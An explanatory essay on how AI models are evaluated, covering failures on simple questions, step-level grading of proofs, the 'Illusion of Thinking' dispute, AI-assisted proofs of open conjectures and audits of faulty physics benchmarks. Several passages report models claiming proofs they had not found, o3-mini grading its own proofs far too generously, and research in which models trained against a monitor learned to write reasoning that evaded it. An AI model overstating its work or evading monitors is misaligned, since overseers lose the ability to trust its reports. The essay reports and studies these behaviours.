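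People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people tried the first version of each family, working alone with pen and paper or a plain notepad, and took a median of about a minute. On the 136 first versions in the final benchmark, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models have a higher pass@1. The 90.8% is inflated because the researchers kept only families whose first version at least three of the four people had solved. On all 315 candidates, people scored 80.3%.

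Nobody asked the same people to answer a whole family four times, so we don't know whether a person would beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. If human mistakes were independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster, as the models' do, but we can't tell from the study how much.

Kelly and colleagues cite SimpleBench, a text-only benchmark from 2024. According to its subtitle, people without special training outperformed the leading models. Such people no longer outperform the leading models on single attempts at *Humanity's First Exam*, which has different questions and includes images.

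Kelly and colleagues checked whether the models failed only the questions that people also found hard. They looked separately at the 86 families whose first version all four people had solved. The models were about as unreliable on these as on the rest, and 13 of the 18 scored slightly lower.

People were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematics and symbols, while models were best at mathematics and worst at pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. This helps explain why the failures look so strange, because we tend to assume that anyone who can solve an olympiad problem can also do what people find much easier, such as counting mugs.

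Writing simple questions was also difficult. The researchers removed 115 of the 251 question families that had passed the human check, mostly because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or grading problems. They acknowledge that a few faults may remain. If a model fails only about a dozen questions, two or three faulty ones could make up a large share of its failures.

### Does narrow reporting keep these failures in place?

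Kelly and colleagues call the failures "a byproduct of modern evaluation design", and Nezhurina and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2024. They argue that labs announce scores on hard tests, so developers work on raising those scores. An average score on a hard test doesn't measure rare mistakes on easy questions, so those mistakes go unnoticed and developers have little reason to fix them.

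Labs mostly report hard tests, such as the mathematics, science and programming benchmarks that were most popular in 2025. Anthropic's November table for Claude Fable 5.2 has no test of elementary questions, but it includes tests of reading charts and using a computer. Both depend on vision, so labs are not ignoring perception.

These averages also hide simple failures. Command R+ had a respectable MMLU score but never solved the Alice problem. A perfect score on a mathematics contest wouldn't show whether a model can count objects in a picture, because the contest doesn't test that. More attempts at the same contest wouldn't show it either. The remedy is to include easy questions, and even an ordinary pass@1 score on them would reveal most of the problem.

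The claim that developers improve mainly what they report is the weakest part of the argument. Scores on popular tests do rise quickly, but labs also choose to report tests on which their models have improved, so the improvement could be a cause of the reporting rather than a result of it. The best evidence for the claim is the history of the Alice problem. If Anthropic did train Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published question, the model learned to solve that question but still failed a very similar one.

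Recent results, however, show that these failures declined even while nobody was reporting them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, before Google published *Humanity's First Exam* on November 24, so Anthropic had no score on this test to advertise. Yet the strict score rose from 49.7% for Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2, and on vision it doubled from 30.5% to 62.4%. OpenAI's models improved from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Labs may have been working on similar failures privately, or general progress may have reduced them.

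Another explanation is that current models are worse at perception than at handling text. This would explain why errors are concentrated in questions with pictures, why extra reasoning helps little and why rival companies' models tend to fail the same question. If neglect were the main cause, we would expect the best models to fail easy questions of every kind, but they now make very few mistakes on easy mathematics. However, weak perception can't explain the Alice problem or the altered riddles, which contain no pictures. The two explanations are compatible, since perception may have lagged partly because so many prestigious tests consist only of text.

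Narrow reporting hides simple failures from readers, but there is little evidence that it stops developers from reducing them. *Humanity's First Exam* now has a public leaderboard, which will allow a better test of this. The exam has 112 published questions and 432 private ones. If errors fall faster after labs start to advertise their scores, on the private questions as well as the published ones, the argument that reporting affects what developers fix will look stronger. If scores improve only on the published questions, developers will have repeated what seems to have happened with Alice.

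## Do correct answers come from sound reasoning?

Except for human votes, nearly all the scores discussed so far depend only on a final result, because results are easy to check. MathArena, a testing project at ETH Zurich, uses a language model to compare answers to research-level mathematics questions with the reference answers. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the model judges 99.65% of responses correctly. Arguments are much harder to grade. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time.

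### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

Consider this problem: what is the largest number *C* for which *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*), whatever positive numbers *a* and *b* are?

The answer is 2. A square is never negative, so (√*a* − √*b*)² ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2√(*ab*). The two sides are equal when *a* = *b*, so no larger *C* works.

Three bad arguments also give 2:

- **Two errors that cancel.** "(*a* + *b*)² equals *a*² + *b*², which is at least 2*ab*, so *a* + *b* ≥ 2√(*ab*)." The first step loses a term, 2*ab*. The last step forgets to take the square root of the 2.
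- **A guessed pattern.** With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, 4 and 9, dividing *a* + *b* by √(*ab*) gives 2, 2.5 and 3.3. The ratio seems to grow from 2, so 2 must be the minimum. It is, but three examples don't prove it.
- **A special case taken as general.** Setting *a* = *b* gives 2*a* ≥ *Ca*, so *C* = 2. This shows only that *C* can't be more than 2.

A grader that checks only the final answer gives all of these full marks. If the question asks for *a* + 4*b* instead of *a* + *b*, the sound method gives the correct answer, 4, while the first bad argument gives 8 and the other two give 5.

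### What the 2025 tests found

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest in which school students write full proofs. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. Four experts with olympiad experience marked the answers, with two marking each problem, and the maximum total was 42 points.

A version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems were public had the best average, 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven of the models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Yet leading models were already matching top contestants on AIME, where each answer is just a number.

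The most common fault was bad logic. Models called crucial steps trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues attribute some odd behaviour to training that rewards a boxed final answer. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but put only 2 in its box.

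Most USAMO problems have no final answer to check, so these results show that the models were bad at writing proofs, but not how often faulty reasoning led to a correct answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study that measured this by hand on 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). When OpenAI's o1 got the final answer right, its whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models.

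*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a benchmark called IneqMath. Olympiad medallists wrote 200 new problems like the one above, which ask for the best constant or the correct sign between two expressions. One model judge checked the final answer, and four others looked for conclusions drawn from single examples, logical gaps, unjustified rounding and arithmetic mistakes. A solution counted as sound only if it passed all five judges. The last column below is the third column divided by the second.

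| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound steps | Share of correct answers that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Of the 29 models, Grok 3 mini gave the most correct answers, but o3 gave the largest number of sound solutions, so grading the steps changed which model came first. The default limit of 10,000 tokens probably lowered some models' scores. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31% on the strict measure, while o1 stayed at 8%.

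The judges were fairly accurate on a set of solutions that people had labelled, though the arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time. The definition of unsound reasoning is a bigger concern. Logical gaps were by far the most common fault, and the judge for these also penalised missing justification, but a solver who skips a step may still be able to justify it. The prompt required rigorous steps, so the low marks are fair as marks for proof-writing, but they overstate how often the models reasoned wrongly.

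On easier problems, correct answers may nearly always come with sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, it was very rare for one of the answer and the working to be correct and the other wrong. It attributes this to the many possible answers to a mathematics problem, which mean that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one. That is less true of olympiad problems whose answer is a simple number that can be guessed from a few examples. The checker was also a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may have missed some bad steps.

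### Full proofs a year later

Models surpassed the USAMO results within months. At the 2025 IMO, a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. The IMO's president confirmed the score, and The Independent quotes him as saying that the graders found the solutions clear and precise. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five problems but was not an official entry.

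MathArena then tested models on the 2026 USAMO. According to Enterprise DNA, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. A jury of three models graded the proofs. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score at that year's IMO. According to NDTV, Xiaohongshu said no language model had done this before under the official judging process.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied an even stricter standard to the same IMO problems, which came out after every model it tested had been trained. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and zero if any essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs.

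Some models have also become much more likely to acknowledge when they can't solve a problem. MathArena's BrokenArXiv tests how a model responds when told to prove a mathematical claim that recent research has shown to be false. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the claim as false in 77 and reported in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. This isn't yet true of all strong models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40% and 54% on the three latest editions, below the 66.7% that a model would score by always declining to give a proof.

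The 2025 finding that leading models can't write rigorous proofs no longer holds for olympiad problems. Machine-checked proofs are even stronger evidence of this. But a model that can write a sound proof when asked may still take shortcuts when it only has to give an answer.

### How often do correct answers rest on flawed arguments?

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether correct answers come from sound reasoning, using physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It left out multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, and questions that only test recall. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution, in numbered steps, to each of the remaining 79 questions, 237 solutions in all.

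The researchers recorded whether the final answer was correct and, separately, the first step that contained a false statement. They did not count skipping a derivation, or trying an approach and dropping it, as an error. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Independently, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then combined the two sets and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

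Among solutions that both people and models labelled, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was any error in 79.3%. They agreed less often on where a solution first went wrong. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

In the final labels, 83 solutions had a wrong answer and 154 a correct one. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step:

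| Role of the false step | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or repaired later | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| A calculation error that did not change the result | 7 |
| In the main argument for the answer | 2 |

One of the two solutions in the last row was for a question about a mute on a violin bridge, which partly asked whether the last quantity in a list would rise or fall. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases. The quantity was a resonance frequency, which goes down for a different reason.

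By the narrowest count, 2 of 154 correct answers (1.3%) rested on a failed argument. Including the seven calculation errors raises the share to 6%. One of those errors was a wrong factor that appeared twice and cancelled out. Both figures are far below those from 2025, but part of the difference comes from the more lenient definition of an error. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the labellers had the reference answers, which makes it easier to overlook a mistake in a solution that ends correctly. GPT-5.5 also helped to label its own solutions.

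### Can another model spot the flaw?

Human experts can't read every solution, so testers would like models to grade the steps. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the 237 solutions. They measured each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The monitors averaged 64% without the reference answer and 80% with it. But nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong final answers, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be chance. A program that only compared final answers with the reference would score 89%. It would catch all 83 wrong answers and never flag a sound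 solution, but it would miss all 24 solutions with a false step and a correct answer.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false reference answers. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged flawed solutions 66 points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had earlier found the exact faulty step without help, it now passed the solution. When the researchers instead attached a wrong reference answer to a sound solution, flags rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step in the middle of the working.

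A benchmark that gives its step grader the reference answer partly grades the answer twice, because a monitor can reasonably rely on an answer it has been told is correct. Hiding the answer avoids this but weakens the grading. Without it, the monitors identified the exact faulty step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. Claude Fable 5 was the best at detecting errors without the answer, with a balanced accuracy of 84%.

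Model graders can also score proofs too highly. In *Proof or Bluff?*, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human experts gave them 0.9. Model graders have improved a great deal since then. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that received 30 points from official graders at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for gold. The system's own checker and a separate jury of models each gave it about 32. Both scored the same two proofs too highly, so adding more model judges would not necessarily have caught the mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders of olympiad solutions, and none matched the experts' scores as closely as the experts matched each other's.

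### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Puzzles avoid the need for a judge, because a simple program can check every move. In June 2025, Apple researchers, including some of those behind the kiwi questions, used four of them in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025):

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
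- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzle grew. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. On Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

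*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. The first was that the researchers had counted the models' failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. This is a clear error in the experiment, and those results are not evidence about reasoning.

The second objection was that some answers were too long for the models' 64,000-token limit, which a list of moves for 13 disks would exceed at about ten tokens per move. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but not wrong moves early in a list.

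Third, Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could produce from memory. Still, the result shows that failing to list 32,767 moves correctly doesn't mean a model lacks the method.

The collapse is partly what we should expect from long lists of moves, even if a model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time. It will complete the 31 moves for five disks 86% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 28% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks less than 1% of the time.

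Two of Apple's findings hold despite these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, but almost always solved the familiar Tower of Hanoi with 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. Giving the models the method also didn't help, so their difficulty was at least partly in carrying out steps reliably. GPT-5.4 had similar trouble with the rules of rare programming languages. Apple's two findings show real weaknesses in early-2025 models, but they don't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion or that later models share the same limits.

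### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Even a perfect step grader would assess only what a model writes, which may not be how it reached its answer. A model can recall an answer or compute one internally, then write plausible steps that lead to it. DeepSeek-Math, for instance, could answer some of its training questions without writing any working. If it had written a solution to one of them, the answer might not have depended on the steps. Yeadon and colleagues cite two 2023 studies to support the claim that written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind an answer.

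A valid proof is valid however the model found it. But someone who reads a sound solution and expects the model to solve the next problem the same way is assuming that the written steps produced the answer. Researchers can test that assumption by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. They can also change the problem, as with *a* + 4*b*, and check whether the method still works.

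Developers may also want to train models on step grades. Yeadon and colleagues cite research in which models learned better from labels for individual steps than from labels for final answers, and other research in which models trained against a monitor learned to write reasoning that evaded it. Goodhart's law applies to step grades too, so if a developer trains a model on them, testers need a different grader, preferably a human, to check the model's reasoning.

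## What shows that the gains are real, and when do scores understate ability?

In 2026, AI models settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. These results are the best evidence that models can solve new problems, because the models can't have memorised answers that nobody had found.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the first version of the conjecture dates from 1884 and the current one from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere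 and isn't zero, the map has an inverse, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

Alpöge posted a map that breaks this rule and gave Claude Fable the credit. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both map to (0, 2, 0). For the first point, 1 + *xy* is zero, and the three lines give 0, −1 + 3 = 2 and 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. Anyone can confirm this by hand, without trusting Anthropic or an answer key. Alpöge says that a friend asked the question and the model did the work.

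### Proofs that a computer has checked

Most new proofs are too long to check by hand in a few minutes. Mathematicians can instead write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms, whereas a correct final answer can come from faulty steps.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. It concerns the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart, which is three for a cube. The original conjecture, from 1957, was that this count never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010 with a shape that exceeds the limit by 5%. The polynomial version, that some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions always limits the count,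 remained open. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls leading an online group project that failed to settle it in 2010. Specialists disagreed about the answer and most would not have bet on either side, according to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, so the model had no consensus to repeat.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by an internal model, along with a Lean proof. The model constructed shapes for which the count grows faster than any polynomial. Huiberts sees little practical use for the result, partly because an AI estimated that the smallest of these shapes has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

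OpenAI's papers of December 4 disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as that sphere. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them. They are smoothly the same if a map between them is smooth in both directions. The function *y* = *x*³ is smooth but does not qualify, because its inverse has a vertical tangent at zero. One exception refutes the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one. The papers also describe infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean proof does not cover.

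Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so people still have to. The most thorough check so far was for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In November, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean community and the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's shared library, describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves that statement and not a different one. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

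### What people contributed

The Riemann proof was a joint effort. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of months of repeated, expert-guided work. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge writes that he chose the direction of the search, which began in an easier setting, and that Claude supplied an essential idea towards the end. The result is clearer evidence of what a leading mathematician and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

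OpenAI's models seem to have needed less help. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results in October, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that the company said most came from one prompt to one AI agent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt, the computing time or the amount of human steering for the Hirsch paper.

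The models also had centuries of human mathematics to draw on. One of OpenAI's two routes to the Poincaré result uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison had defined with two colleagues (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). The Lean proof follows the other route. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom on an earlier OpenAI proof. He complains that AI proofs often take ideas from the literature without citing them, and he doubts that the model found the earlier proof on its own. The complaint about credit is fair, but human mathematicians also build on published work, and in these cases no one had managed to combine the published ideas into a proof.

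### Peak ability and consistency

A mathematician needs to find a proof only once, so pass@k is the right measure for this kind of work, though it is a poor measure of how often a model succeeds.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%, in its October batch. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems posed. Of the results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics.

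A success rate of 6% is extraordinary on problems that experts had failed to solve. But readers can't estimate the rate without knowing how many attempts failed, and labs don't always publish that. When OpenAI released ten earlier proofs and said each had cost under $2,000, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. These results also don't show whether a model would find the same proof on a second attempt. And proving a famous conjecture doesn't make a model more reliable on simple questions, some of which the latest models still get wrong every time.

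### The physics audit

Ordinary benchmarks can also understate what models can do. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, noticed that physicists were reporting strong results from models that scored poorly on advanced physics tests. The Yale-led team had physics faculty and graduate researchers review questions from six benchmarks and decide what was at fault for each apparent failure.

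Models sometimes lost credit because of a fault in the grading program, the reference answer or the question itself. On a question about a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal, but the grading program compared how the two were written and gave no credit. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos *θ*. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the reference answer was −√2 instead of the correct 2 − √2. Other questions could not be answered, such as one that asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives neither a distance nor a speed.

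On four of the tests, the experts dropped any question that was faulty or had a faulty reference answer. On the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired the fault if they could. Ansari and colleagues then tested the models again, with a language model as the grader. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's results. The fourth column gives the average number of questions the model got right, which is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

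| Test | Questions | Score | Average number right | Errors due to test / grader / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 27 → 79 | 13 / 40 / 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 | 26 / 48 / 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 75 | 18 / 3 / 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 | 86 / 4 / 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 | 30 / unknown / 2 |
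| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23 → 47 | 21 / unknown / 5 |

On the first three tests, the experts traced 148 of 152 errors to the test or the grader and the other four to the model. The result is clearest for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where the number of answers marked right rose three- to fivefold because the new grader recognised correct answers written in a different form. All three tests take their questions from public exercises and exams, so the model may have seen some of them in training. This makes its corrected scores above 90% weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear.

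By contrast, the whole 31-point rise on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, comes from dropping 86 questions. The model got about five fewer questions right after the correction than before it. The rise is legitimate only if the dropped questions were faulty. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions that the model had failed, and disagreed on 24 before a third person decided. In 13 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the test and the other blamed the model. Putting all 13 questions back and counting them as failures would lower the corrected score from 79% to about 71%, which is still far above the 47% before the correction.

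The choice of questions to review also favours the model. On the four tests where the experts dropped questions, they had reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so they would have missed any undeserved credit on the others. This probably matters less than it seems to for HLE-Physics. If ten of the 104 questions that the model had passed were also faulty, and it had always received credit for them, removing them would leave a score of about 77%.

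CritPt is the hardest to interpret. Its official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. By those answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they reviewed, before anyone had repaired the wording. Its official score on all 70 questions was 32.3%. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, so most of the gap must come from the answer key, the grader or the way the testers ran the model. Ansari and colleagues can't say which without the official answers. A separate correction also suggests that the official scores understate ability. Anthropic had experts revise 31 of the CritPt questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

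Another worry is that reviewers had help from AI, since people who read a plausible solution first may be too ready to accept it. On the four tests with dropped questions, reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. On the other two, they could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves.

CMT-Benchmark offers the fairest comparison because the grader stayed the same and the experts kept 49 of the 50 questions. They repaired 29 of those, mostly by adding missing assumptions or correcting the answer, and the score rose by 26 points. I would not put much weight on the exact corrected scores, but I doubt these problems could explain rises of this size on five of the six tests.

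The audit also shows what the model still gets wrong. On the corrected tests, it gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of 462 questions. On one, it found the right three numbers (48, 16 and 128) every time but then added their reciprocals, when the correct answer was the sum of the numbers. On another, it used a wavelength despite an instruction to leave it out. On others, it ignored a special case that the question allowed, or applied a correct result from a paper to a situation where it doesn't hold. The model was also not fully reliable. On HLE-Physics, it had a 91% chance of getting at least one right answer in four attempts, compared with 79% in a single attempt.

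### Why faulty questions matter more as models improve

The problems in Humanity's Last Exam extend beyond physics. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that 29% of the reference answers conflicted with published research. If all of those answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71%. Epoch AI's June 2026 corrections showed that FrontierMath had similar problems.

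A wrong reference answer usually lowers a good model's score, because a correct solution won't match it. An incorrect solution will match only if it makes the same mistake or, on a multiple-choice question, by a lucky guess. Suppose that 10% of a test's questions are impossible to get right. A model that solves half of the sound questions scores 45%, and faulty questions make up 18% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound questions scores 85.5%, and the faulty share of its failures is 69%. So when the best models stop improving on a test, faulty questions may be the reason.

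Errors can also raise scores, as the lenient checks in SWE-bench Verified did, so the physics audit is not a reason to add 30 points to every published score.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Deveci and Ataman found that when a new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google improved on one benchmark, it generally improved on others of the same type too. If models were only learning particular tests, we might expect a model to do well on some and badly on others.

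The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, depends on this pattern. It gives each model a single ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit the published scores. The same gain in ability can raise scores on different tests by very different amounts. For example, if three tests have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0, 3 and 6, a model whose ability rises from 3 to 4 goes from 95% to 98% on the easy test, from 50% to 73% on the middle one and from 5% to 12% on the hard one.

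Deveci and Ataman also observed that scores tend to drop when a harder benchmark appears, and took this as a sign that gains are often specific to one benchmark. The formula suggests a milder reading, that a harder test lowers every model's score even if the earlier gains were real. Deveci and Ataman mention this possibility themselves, along with contamination of the older tests.

The correlation could also arise because labs train for the same things. If every lab adds more programming and mathematics problems to its training each year, scores in both subjects will rise together, even if training in one doesn't improve the other. Any two scores that rise over time will also be correlated across a set of old and new models. The index can't distinguish a general ability from similar training across labs, because both would fit the formula.

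Results on tasks that labs don't usually target are more informative. One example is the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which models got better at before the test existed. Another is proofs of open problems, although labs do train models to do mathematics.

### Can rankings survive when scores don't?

According to Quanta Magazine, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that a test can be a poor measure of how good a model is and still show which of two models is better, as ImageNet did.

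For language models, the main obstacle is that some have been trained much more than others on the type of question a test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave open models the same extra training on such questions before testing them. Newer models had outscored older ones trained with similar amounts of computation, but most of that lead disappeared after the extra training. This supports the rival explanation that much of the apparent progress came from preparation, at least for the models and tests of that time.

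Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. With ordinary testing, benchmarks often ranked the models differently. When every model first trained on each benchmark's practice material, the rankings agreed much better, and a single factor accounted for nearly all the differences in scores. So a general ability seems to exist, and unequal practice hides it. Outsiders can't easily repeat this with the leading closed models, because it requires retraining them.

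The physics audit is a small check of Hardt's argument. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all six benchmarks. Correction left the order of the three models unchanged on four of them, although scores rose by as much as 82 points. On PHYBench, one of the exceptions, Gemini led with 46.5% before correction and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 26.5%, but afterwards GPT-5.6 Sol was narrowly ahead. A faulty question tends to lower all models' scores alike, but a grader that rejects certain ways of writing a formula lowers the scores of the models that write that way, so the ranking is wrong too.

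### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a checkable result, such as a proof or a number. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on such tasks and on open-ended ones. But they also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

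There is good reason to expect such a gap. When a program can mark the answers, a developer can train a model on millions of problems, and a user can run the model many times and keep the attempt that passes. Neither method works well for a business plan or a research proposal, because someone has to read and judge each one.

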